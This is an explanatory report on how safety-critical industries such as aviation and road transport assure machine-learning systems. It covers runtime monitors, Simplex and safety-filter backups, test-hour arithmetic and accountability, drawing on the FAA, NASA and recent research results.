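# Runtime assurance and enforceable accountability for AI in safety-critical industries

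## Safety-critical industries, and why testing before release is not enough

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, hospital ventilators, railway signalling and reactor shutdown systems. The industries that build and operate these systems have long had to show that a system is acceptably safe before the public depends on it, usually to a regulator with the power to refuse. Many of them now use, or want to use, machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It appeals to them because it works on tasks such as spotting a pedestrian in a camera image, where hand-written rules have never done well. But the established ways of showing that a system is safe do not suit machine learning well, so attention has turned to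 what happens after release.

Runtime assurance is the technical part of the response. Equipment monitors the system while it operates and, when it detects a danger, triggers an action such as a switch to a backup, an alarm or a shutdown. The legal part is enforceable accountability, under which an identified party must answer for the system to someone who can impose a consequence. Governments are also writing general-purpose rules for AI, which apply across sectors or to general-purpose models. It is an open question whether aviation, road transport and medicine will settle their own requirements before those rules are finished.

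### How these industries earn confidence

No system is perfectly safe, so engineers work to a threshold. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting. The same aircraft may therefore face one standard in military use and another when it carries paying passengers.

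In civil aviation the threshold has numbers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sorts failures by their worst effect and gives each class a maximum probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out these guideline values for large aeroplanes, as averages per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
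| Minor | Slight loss of function or safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the one-in-a-billion figure is derived. The target for a large aircraft is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If the aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one per billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

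Engineers then have to show that a design meets the target. They begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong and how badly. They use it to derive requirements, which they develop into a specification, then a design and finally code. At each step they must be able to trace every element back to the requirement that justifies it. Verification checks the product against its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes a safe and useful system. *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, defines correctness formally. Let ψ describe the starting conditions and φ the requirements. The system is correct if, whenever ψ holds and the system runs, it finishes in a state where φ holds. Goodloe calls a φ that is precise enough for this definition an actionable specification, and it also defines what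 counts as misbehaviour. For the most critical aviation software, testers must exercise every entry and exit point in the code, every outcome of every decision, and every outcome of each condition inside a decision.

The developer collects the results in an assurance case (called a "safety case" in many industries), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Certification is an authorised body's formal decision that the system meets stated criteria. This approach has a very good record in aviation. The National Academies note that, at the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before experiencing a fatal accident.

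### Where a learned model breaks the chain

All of this depends on someone being able to write down what each part should do. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes why this is harder for learned models than for conventional software. A designer of conventional software can derive low-level requirements from high-level ones and explain why the low-level requirements cover the high-level ones. The lowest level of a learned model is a neural network, perhaps thousands of numerical weights performing basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace a given weight to a requirement. Goodloe illustrates the problem with a program that classifies pictures of birds. The developers may have many gigabytes of examples, but it is unclear what a specification of a hummingbird would look like.

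Test coverage is not a meaningful measure for neural networks. Testers can choose inputs that activate every artificial neuron in a network, but Goodloe remarks that this is neither difficult nor informative, because the network's behaviour depends on the data rather than on branches of code.

An AI system's safety also depends on surroundings that its training data may not represent. Engineers can completely map the closed world of a caged factory robot, but a car on a public road meets obstacles and behaviour that no one listed in advance. A model's output cannot be trusted outside the range of its training data. That range is hard to define for camera images, because almost every picture is very different from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Current methods also cannot reliably determine whether a new input lies inside the range. A car can therefore injure someone while every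 component works as built, because it has met a situation beyond its abilities. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard for this kind of hazard, called "safety of the intended functionality".

A National Academies committee compares a 5 percent error rate, which is considered excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can achieve. The comparison is loose because one figure measures errors per image and the other measures failures of a whole subsystem, and a single misread video frame seldom causes a crash. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, and the committee judges it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

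The usual way to cope with an open world is to limit the conditions in which a system is approved to operate. These conditions are called its operational domain, and they can include places, weather, speeds or, in medicine, a group of patients. A self-driving car, for example, might be approved only for dry motorways in daylight. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because conditions inside the domain can change after release, and someone or something has to notice when the system leaves the domain.

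Some learned models have this problem less than others. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that alerts pilots and advises them how to manoeuvre. Engineers already knew how to build such systems conventionally, so they can write actionable specifications and test a neural network against them. The hard cases are mainly in perception, where demand for machine learning is also greatest.

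### The arithmetic of testing

Ordinary products can be tested without specifications, by running them long enough to see whether they fail. This does not work for the rates in the last row of the table, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a clean run of n hours, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

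$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand hours of operation without failure supports a claim of no more than 3 failures per thousand hours. To support a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours, the system must run for about 3 billion hours without failing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Even then, the claim would cover only the version that flew and the conditions it flew in. If the developer retrains the model during that time, it is strictly speaking a new system, and the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

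In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued against life-testing, well before neural networks were seriously considered for the cockpit. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program's falling failure rate as its programmers removed faults, then extrapolated. By that estimate, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

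Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, but they point out that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. For a perception model, the test equipment includes an entire simulated world.

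The same formula applies on the road, but less testing is needed because human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating the reliability of autonomous vehicles by driving them would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on that research, gives the example of a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles of driving without a death.

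Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has now driven about that far. It reports over 270 million miles up to the end of June 2026, with 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. This means roughly 185 crashes against a human benchmark of about 1,025, which is enough for a meaningful comparison. The evidence is strong, but it came from operation on public roads over distances that no developer could have covered before release. It is also limited to one operational domain, since Quartz (2026) reports that the vehicles travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

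There is a fair objection to all these calculations, which is that they treat the system as a sealed box. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the point that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the sensible question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the mathematics. Let $p_{nf}$ be the probability that the software contains no fault at all, and $p_{F|f}$ the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour. The probability of surviving n hours is then

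$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_{F|f})^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. Close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code can justify a high value for the first term, say 0.9. One aircraft type in ten might still contain a fault, so operating experience has to supply the remaining confidence. Rushby cites a worst-case analysis in which about a tenth of the n hours must already have passed without failure. For a billion-hour claim, that still appears to require 100 million failure-free hours. In practice the regulator needs only part of the claim at a time. A new type enters service with few aircraft, flight tests can support the claim for the first six months, experience from those months can support it for the next six, and the authorities can ground the fleet if a fault is found.

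This is a good account of why conventional aircraft software can be trustworthy without a thousand years of tests. It also identifies what a learned model lacks. A value for $p_{nf}$ has to come from requirements, a visible design and development records, but Rushby observes that machine learning has only the training data. Littlewood and Strigini would question the conventional case too, since they find little hard evidence of how much reliability the recommended development practices deliver. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and allows disciplined development methods instead, but those methods have much less to work with when there are no written requirements.

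### Monitoring, verification and assurance at runtime

If evidence before release runs out early, some of the protection has to operate alongside the system. Engineers use several overlapping names for this. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA memorandum written to inform the FAA and the bodies that draft industry standards, separate them:

- Runtime monitoring is the observation of a system, its functions or its environment while it operates.
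- Runtime verification is a specialised form of monitoring, in which the monitor's response is the result of a verification procedure that it runs on its inputs during operation. For most purposes Brat and Pai treat the two as the same thing.
- Runtime assurance is monitoring joined to one or more functions that it triggers, such as recovery, a switch to a backup, a warning or a shutdown.

An autopilot with a learned component might have to keep a drone inside a fixed boundary. Tracking the drone's position is monitoring. Verification also checks each position against a precise statement of the boundary. With runtime assurance, a backup function (a simpler, trusted controller) takes over if the drone crosses the boundary or is about to.

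The boundary is easy to check because someone can write it down. Goodloe notes that no comparable check can establish, in flight, that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird. Runtime assurance therefore still requires a specification, but one that engineers may be able to write, such as a limit on position or speed.

Brat and Pai attach two conditions to runtime assurance. The developer must still assure the underlying system, and must verify that the operational domains assumed in designing the monitor and the backup match those in which they actually work. A monitor designed for clear weather may not protect reliably in fog, which may be when the learned model needs it.

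### Who answers for the system

A backup system can limit harm, but it cannot be held accountable by having to pay compensation or losing a licence. The FAA says in its roadmap that AI may have some control authority over particular flight functions but "is not accountable for anything". The designer and the maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. The agency reasons that responsibility shifts from the human operator towards the designer as automation takes over work that people used to do, and that calling AI a colleague or copilot obscures who is responsible.

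*Accountability for AI Enabled Systems used in Critical Decision-making* (Lacher, 2024) distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Authority is the power to perform a function and responsibility is the obligation to perform it. Both can pass to a machine, but only a human or a human organisation can be accountable. A pilot flying by sight looks for other aircraft, decides how to avoid them and is accountable for the result. In the digital mode of flight that NASA is studying, automation would do most of that work, and Lacher places accountability largely with the operator. Designers, maintainers and data suppliers could also be held accountable, so accountability has to be assigned in advance.

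Enforceable accountability requires four things. First, a named party must be responsible, because an injured person has nobody to pursue if each supplier in a chain can point to the next. Second, that party needs a duty specific enough to breach, such as "keep the vehicle within its operational domain"; "use AI responsibly" is probably too vague. Third, there must be evidence of what happened. Fourth, a regulator, court or contracting partner must be able to impose a consequence, such as a fine, damages or the loss of permission to operate.

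Learned models make evidence especially hard to obtain, because engineers may be unable to tell from the outcome alone why a network produced a given output. Goodloe recommends a recorder like an aircraft's black box that captures enough detail about inputs and internal behaviour for investigators to work out the cause of an accident. Goodloe adds that such a recorder does little for assurance before release.

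## Keeping an untrusted controller within safe limits

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers through a town centre at up to 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A learned model interprets the sensor data and sets the steering, throttle and brakes. No practical amount of testing can show that this model will never drive into anything. But engineers can build the shuttle to follow the model's commands only while a much simpler system could still stop the shuttle in time. Much of what they would have had to prove about the model they can then prove about the simpler system, which they can analyse with ordinary mathematics.

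The model is the primary controller, the capable but unproven component that normally controls the system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof does not depend on how the primary controller works, so it can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. Verification does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and developers need not repeat it after retraining the model.

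### The four parts

Brat and Pai divide the architecture into input assurance, a monitor, decision logic and a backup function.

Input assurance checks that the monitor and the backup receive trustworthy data, and that each receives the data meant for it. On the shuttle, it might compare wheel speed with the speed from satellite navigation, or reject a distance reading that has not changed for a second. The learned model can use the same checked data, as well as camera images that nobody would rely on for safety.

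The monitor checks what it observes against precisely stated conditions. Some concern the vehicle's relation to its surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle at the current speed. Others concern the model's output (whether a steering angle is too sharp for the speed), its operating environment (whether rain is heavier than the operational domain allows) or the steps of its computation.

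When the monitor finds a violation, the decision logic disconnects the model and connects the backup. It also needs a rule for returning control to the model. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the violation ends, which can cause rapid switching if the model causes the violation again. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a full stop followed by a human operator's approval.

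The backup function has far less to do than the model. The shuttle's backup only has to bring the vehicle to a standstill, not reach the next stop or find a way round a parked van, so it is simple enough to verify.

### Safe now and safe later

The rule for the shuttle is that it must not touch an obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that satisfy such a rule the constraint set. They explain that checking this set is not enough, because a system can satisfy the rule when a violation is already unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to use a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only the states from which the available control can still prevent harm.

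Write x for the state of the system, here its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The safe set $C_S$ is a part of the constraint set with the property

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

when a suitable controller acts within the machine's physical limits. A system that starts in the safe set can therefore stay there for good. The set depends on the brakes as well as on the rule, and weaker brakes make it smaller.

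For the shuttle and a stationary obstacle, one formula describes it:

$$h = d - \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration they then produce. The term in brackets is the stopping distance, so h is the distance to spare, and the shuttle is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the shuttle travels 5 m during the delay and 12.5 m while braking, or 17.5 m in all. If it is still travelling at 10 m/s when the obstacle is 15 m away, it has broken no rule, but it will hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even if the backup takes over at once.

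Few real machines allow such a simple formula. Engineers can compute a safe region in advance, which leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the methods scale badly to complicated machines and tend to exclude many safe states. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends in a state where the system can remain, such as a standstill for a shuttle, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its errors can grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

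### Switching to the backup

The simplest way to use the safe set is to switch controllers when the system reaches the set's edge. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this design, called Simplex. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety…*).

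Many times a second, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's proposed command would lead to one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the decision logic sends the backup's command. The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in the safe set, each accepted command keeps it there, and the backup can keep it there from any state in which it takes over.

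The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots and entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet repeatedly radioed the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

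Auto GCAS continuously projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over and holds the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots accept it partly because it matches their training.

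According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Avoiding interference helps to prevent collisions because pilots lose the system's protection if they switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From their choices the designers derived a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the terrain. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an intervention inside that window is not a nuisance. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, and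 the system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling.

The Arizona rescue is strong evidence that the approach works in the conditions it was built for. Those conditions are favourable because the ground does not move, it has been mapped, and engineers know very well how an F-16 flies. The primary controller was a person, so the rescue does not show how often a learned model would need rescuing.

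### Altering the command as little as possible

A switch can be a crude instrument. If the shuttle's only intervention is full braking, its passengers will feel every one, and frequent switching wears out the machinery. A safety filter leaves the primary controller connected and changes its command only as much as safety requires. If $u_{des}$ is the command the model wants and $u_{act}$ the one that reaches the vehicle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

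$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{des} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

The constraint on the right is the control barrier condition. As before, h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore allows the margin h to shrink quickly while it is large, only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. With α(h) = kh, the margin stays at or above $h(0)e^{-kt}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

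The shuttle makes this concrete. To keep the algebra short, leave out the half-second delay, so that $h = d - v^2/2b$. If a is the acceleration, then $dh/dt = -v - va/b$, and the barrier condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right)$$

With braking of 4 m/s² and k set at 0.5 per second, the filter imposes these limits on a shuttle moving at 10 m/s:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
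|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 40 m | +4 m/s² (free to speed up) |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² (half braking) |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) |

When the obstacle is 22.5 m away, the filter applies half braking if the model is holding its speed and changes nothing if the model is already braking at 3 m/s². A larger k would make the filter intervene later and more sharply.

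Finding a suitable h is difficult because it must guarantee that some command within the machine's limits always satisfies the condition. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say this is still an open problem for complicated machines. They add that the optimisation can fail to find an answer in time, or at all if constraints conflict. They also list rapid switching near the edge of the safe set as a weakness of filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a cure for it. Both can be right, because the ideal filter responds smoothly to the state, but a small fluctuation near the edge can turn the constraint on and off.

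### When the model of the machine is wrong

All these guarantees depend on a mathematical model of the machine, and for the shuttle that model includes a figure for the brakes. Suppose it rains and the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s². The shuttle now needs 5 m for the delay and 25 m for the braking, or 30 m altogether. A monitor set for dry road still waits until the obstacle is 17.5 m away. The delay uses up 5 m, and over the remaining 12.5 m the brakes reduce the speed only to

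$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 12.5} \approx 7 \text{ m/s}$$

The shuttle hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h, even though no part of it has malfunctioned. The monitor calculated correctly, and the backup braked as hard as the road allowed.

One remedy is for the monitor to always assume a wet road, but the shuttle would then start emergency stops 12.5 m earlier than necessary on every dry day. A speed limit of 7.4 m/s in the rain would bring the wet stopping distance back to 17.5 m, and restricting the operational domain to dry roads would avoid the problem altogether, but both require a person or system to detect reliably that the road is wet.

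Jäger and colleagues faced the same problem with a real wheeled delivery robot, which had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. As backups they used two versions of a conventional path-following program, a slower one that could recover from a wider range of errors and a faster one that could recover from a narrower range. Before the tests, they computed the position and heading errors from which each version would provably return without breaking the 1 m limit, for different bends in the path. While the robot drove, the monitor predicted its state a short time ahead and switched to a backup if neither version could recover from the predicted state. To simulate a fault, they reversed the primary controller's turning commands.

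The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres, for different look-ahead times. Both right-hand columns come from circular paths.

| Look-ahead | Simulation identical to the model | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 s | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

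In 4,000 runs of the matching simulation, a look-ahead of one control step was enough, as the theory predicted. With the same setting, the real robot strayed more than 11 m. A longer look-ahead brought it back within the limit, and the researchers then had a neural network trained to imitate a human driver control the robot on an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path over three runs, excluding the start and end of the route, and the backup stepped in about once per run. The checks took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at most, in a control cycle of 50 ms.

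The design can be made to work, but the look-ahead was set by trial and error. The proof does not cover wheel slip, and a surface more slippery than the test track could need an even longer look-ahead. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a threshold calibrated by testing is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee. Jäger and colleagues accept this and propose to include slip and slow actuators in the proof.

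### The cost of caution, and Synergistic Simplex

Wider safety margins protect against errors in the model, but they also cause needless interventions. Nesti and colleagues faced this problem with a rover that had to drive along a corridor about two metres wide. They kept the safety zones at its sides small, because larger ones would have repeatedly stopped the rover for walls it was not going to hit. The acceptable rate of needless interventions depends on what the system is used for. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors can reopen unnecessarily quite often as long as they never close on a person.

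For road vehicles, much of the problem is that a simple monitor has very little information about the scene. An earlier design called Perception Simplex gave a self-driving car a second obstacle detector that uses laser ranging (lidar) and geometry instead of learning. This detector provably finds any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. At greater distances the guarantee covers only taller obstacles, which limits how fast the car can go and still always stop in time. If the learned model misses an obstacle that the geometric detector finds, the car brakes to a halt. But the geometric detector cannot recognise lanes, so the car may also halt for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

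*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. When the safety layer rejects a manoeuvre, it sends the obstacle's location to the learned planner, which can then propose another route. It overrides the planner only if the new route is unsafe as well. The safety layer also receives the lane boundaries that the learned model has found. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything beyond that.

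Designers of safety layers normally refuse all input from learned components. The main contribution of Bansal and colleagues is a rule for when an exception is harmless. They draw a graph in which an arrow runs from one function to another if a fault can pass along it. The safety layer may use lane detection because no path of arrows connects lane detection with the learned obstacle detector, the component that needs protection. It may not use a processing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both detectors. They also exclude anything computed from the learned detector's output, since this would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

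Under this rule the original guarantee survives. If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the probability that its fault reaches the driving commands is zero. If lane detection fails as well, neither design guarantees anything, but the risks differ. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault reaches the driving commands directly, $f_2$ the same for an obstacle fault, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability of failure is then:

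- $f_1$ with Perception Simplex
- $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ with Synergistic Simplex
- $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ with no safety layer

If each of the three probabilities were one half, the results would be 50, 62.5 and 75 percent.

The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, running each set-up ten times. They placed a parked obstacle in the car's path and suppressed the learned model's response to it. The unprotected car crashed every time, while both protected cars stopped every time. When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex finished only 10 percent of its journeys. Synergistic Simplex finished 70 percent, taking about 15 seconds for each completed journey, against 10.5 for the unprotected car. The researchers tested the replanning link in a different simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39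 runs. The two links have not yet run together in one vehicle.

The improvement from 10 to 70 percent is large, but it came under easy conditions, with clear daylight, no traffic, working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane boundaries. Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption of correct lane boundaries by comparing lane detection to brakes. Every design of this kind assumes that the brakes work, and a car that misreads its lane is dangerous whatever its safety layer does. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can certify brakes by established methods, whereas lane detection relies on learned perception, whose failures the safety layer is meant to guard against. Lane detection and learned obstacle detection also use the same sensors, so snow or low sun could make the system miss a parked car and misplace the lane markings at the same moment. Perception Simplex would then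 still brake for the car, but Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle.

### Faults that the monitor shares or cannot see

A common cause of this kind threatens any runtime assurance system, because a backup is meant to keep working when the primary controller fails. If 1 percent of the shuttle's emergencies happen in fog so thick that the monitor is blind too, improving the backup will not prevent a failure in those cases. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor be as independent of the main system as possible, and that it keep working in conditions that disable the main system.

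Nesti and colleagues separated a neural network from its safety monitor on a rover's single computer, using a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One machine ran the neural network and had an internet connection. The other read the lidar, ran the monitor and drove the motors. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. When they imitated an attacker by doubling the network's speed commands, the monitor kept the rover within its limits near the walls. The separation contains crashes, delays and intrusions within the network's virtual machine, but both machines relied on the same lidar, so a faulty reading would have affected both.

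Wrong measurements can make the protection itself dangerous. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers added checks on the supporting equipment, and the system will not act if it finds a fault there. That is sensible when a pilot is on board, but a driverless shuttle that disabled its monitor would have nobody to take over and would have to stop while it still could. Errors of interpretation are harder to catch than broken sensors. Zheng and colleagues describe a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. All the reasoning that follows may be formally correct, but it assumes the pedestrian is not there. Detecting images unlike anything in the training data might help, but that is a separate problem with its own methods.

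Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. The shuttle can usually stop, though not on a level crossing. An aeroplane can circle only while it has fuel, and a hospital ventilator has to keep the patient breathing whatever its software does. Sometimes two dangers require different responses. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace, a design with separate monitors may avoid the ground first, as a pilot would, and cross the airspace boundary in doing so. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

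Finally, a monitor protects only against what its designers designed it to check. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip required checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or run out of its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also projected the mission's progress raised this to 73 percent, although it detected only 59 percent of the faults and the car still entered forbidden areas in 15 percent of runs. On the shuttle, some of these failures would only be annoying, but entering a street that the fire brigade has closed would be a safety failure even if the shuttle drove smoothly.

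### NASA's four principles

Brat and Pai base their recommendations to the aviation authorities on four principles:

1. The runtime assurance system must itself be highly trusted.
2. The evidence for it must match the severity of the worst accident it is there to prevent.
3. That evidence may not be weaker than the evidence for the system it observes.
4. Adding it does not remove the duty to assure the main function.

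The first three follow from the design. An unverified backup is another possible source of failure, and it can override everything else. The fourth is less welcome to developers, because part of the appeal of runtime assurance is that it seems to offer a way to avoid the difficulty of assuring learned models. Hobbs and colleagues count it as a benefit that the primary controller need not conform to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it, but they too say that some confidence in it is still needed.

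A simple calculation supports the stricter view. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 percent. If that means it works in 98 of every 100 emergencies, it is an excellent safeguard for pilots who rarely need it. But if it backed up a learned model that got into trouble once every 1,000 hours, the aircraft would still crash about once every 50,000 hours, 20,000 times more often than the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet that limit with the same safeguard, the model could need rescuing at most once every 20 million hours, and its developers would have to produce evidence for that figure.

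## Detecting when a learned model can no longer be relied on

A monitor that keeps a vehicle inside its safe set compares a distance or speed with a limit that engineers can calculate, but they can't calculate such a limit for perception. If the shuttle's camera model reports an empty road, no formula can determine from the image whether the report is true, which is why a learned model is used in the first place. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) attributes this difficulty to the lack of independent knowledge of the world against which to check the model. Monitors for learned models therefore check for indirect signs of error, such as an unfamiliar input, low confidence, disagreement between sensors or an output that changes implausibly.

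### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a new input resembles the model's training data. The monitor scores each image or sensor reading and rejects it if the score crosses a threshold.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The researchers computed four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. They marked the most extreme values of each property as off limits, and the monitor rejects any new image with a property in those ranges.

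A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so Dario and colleagues added two more monitors. An operational-domain monitor checks that the aircraft is on an approved approach path, using its position and attitude, which other sensors would supply. This check follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it. A "model-scope" monitor examines numbers inside the network, just before its output, and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

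The researchers tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the network's training data. The figures are percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operational domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
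| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly catch different errors. But together they still missed half the errors, and about three in four of their rejections were unnecessary. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with these monitors would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

They also damaged the images on purpose. With a little random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected practically everything, including the 68 percent of images that the network still read correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those failures. A threshold on brightness or edges can therefore reject far too many images with one kind of damage and miss most of the failures caused by another.

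### Uncertainty estimates

Most networks attach a confidence score to each output, and the simplest uncertainty monitor rejects outputs with low scores. This monitor misses mistakes that have high scores, as well as objects the network overlooked, which have no score. Other methods measure how much outputs differ between several trained networks, or between repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. However, networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

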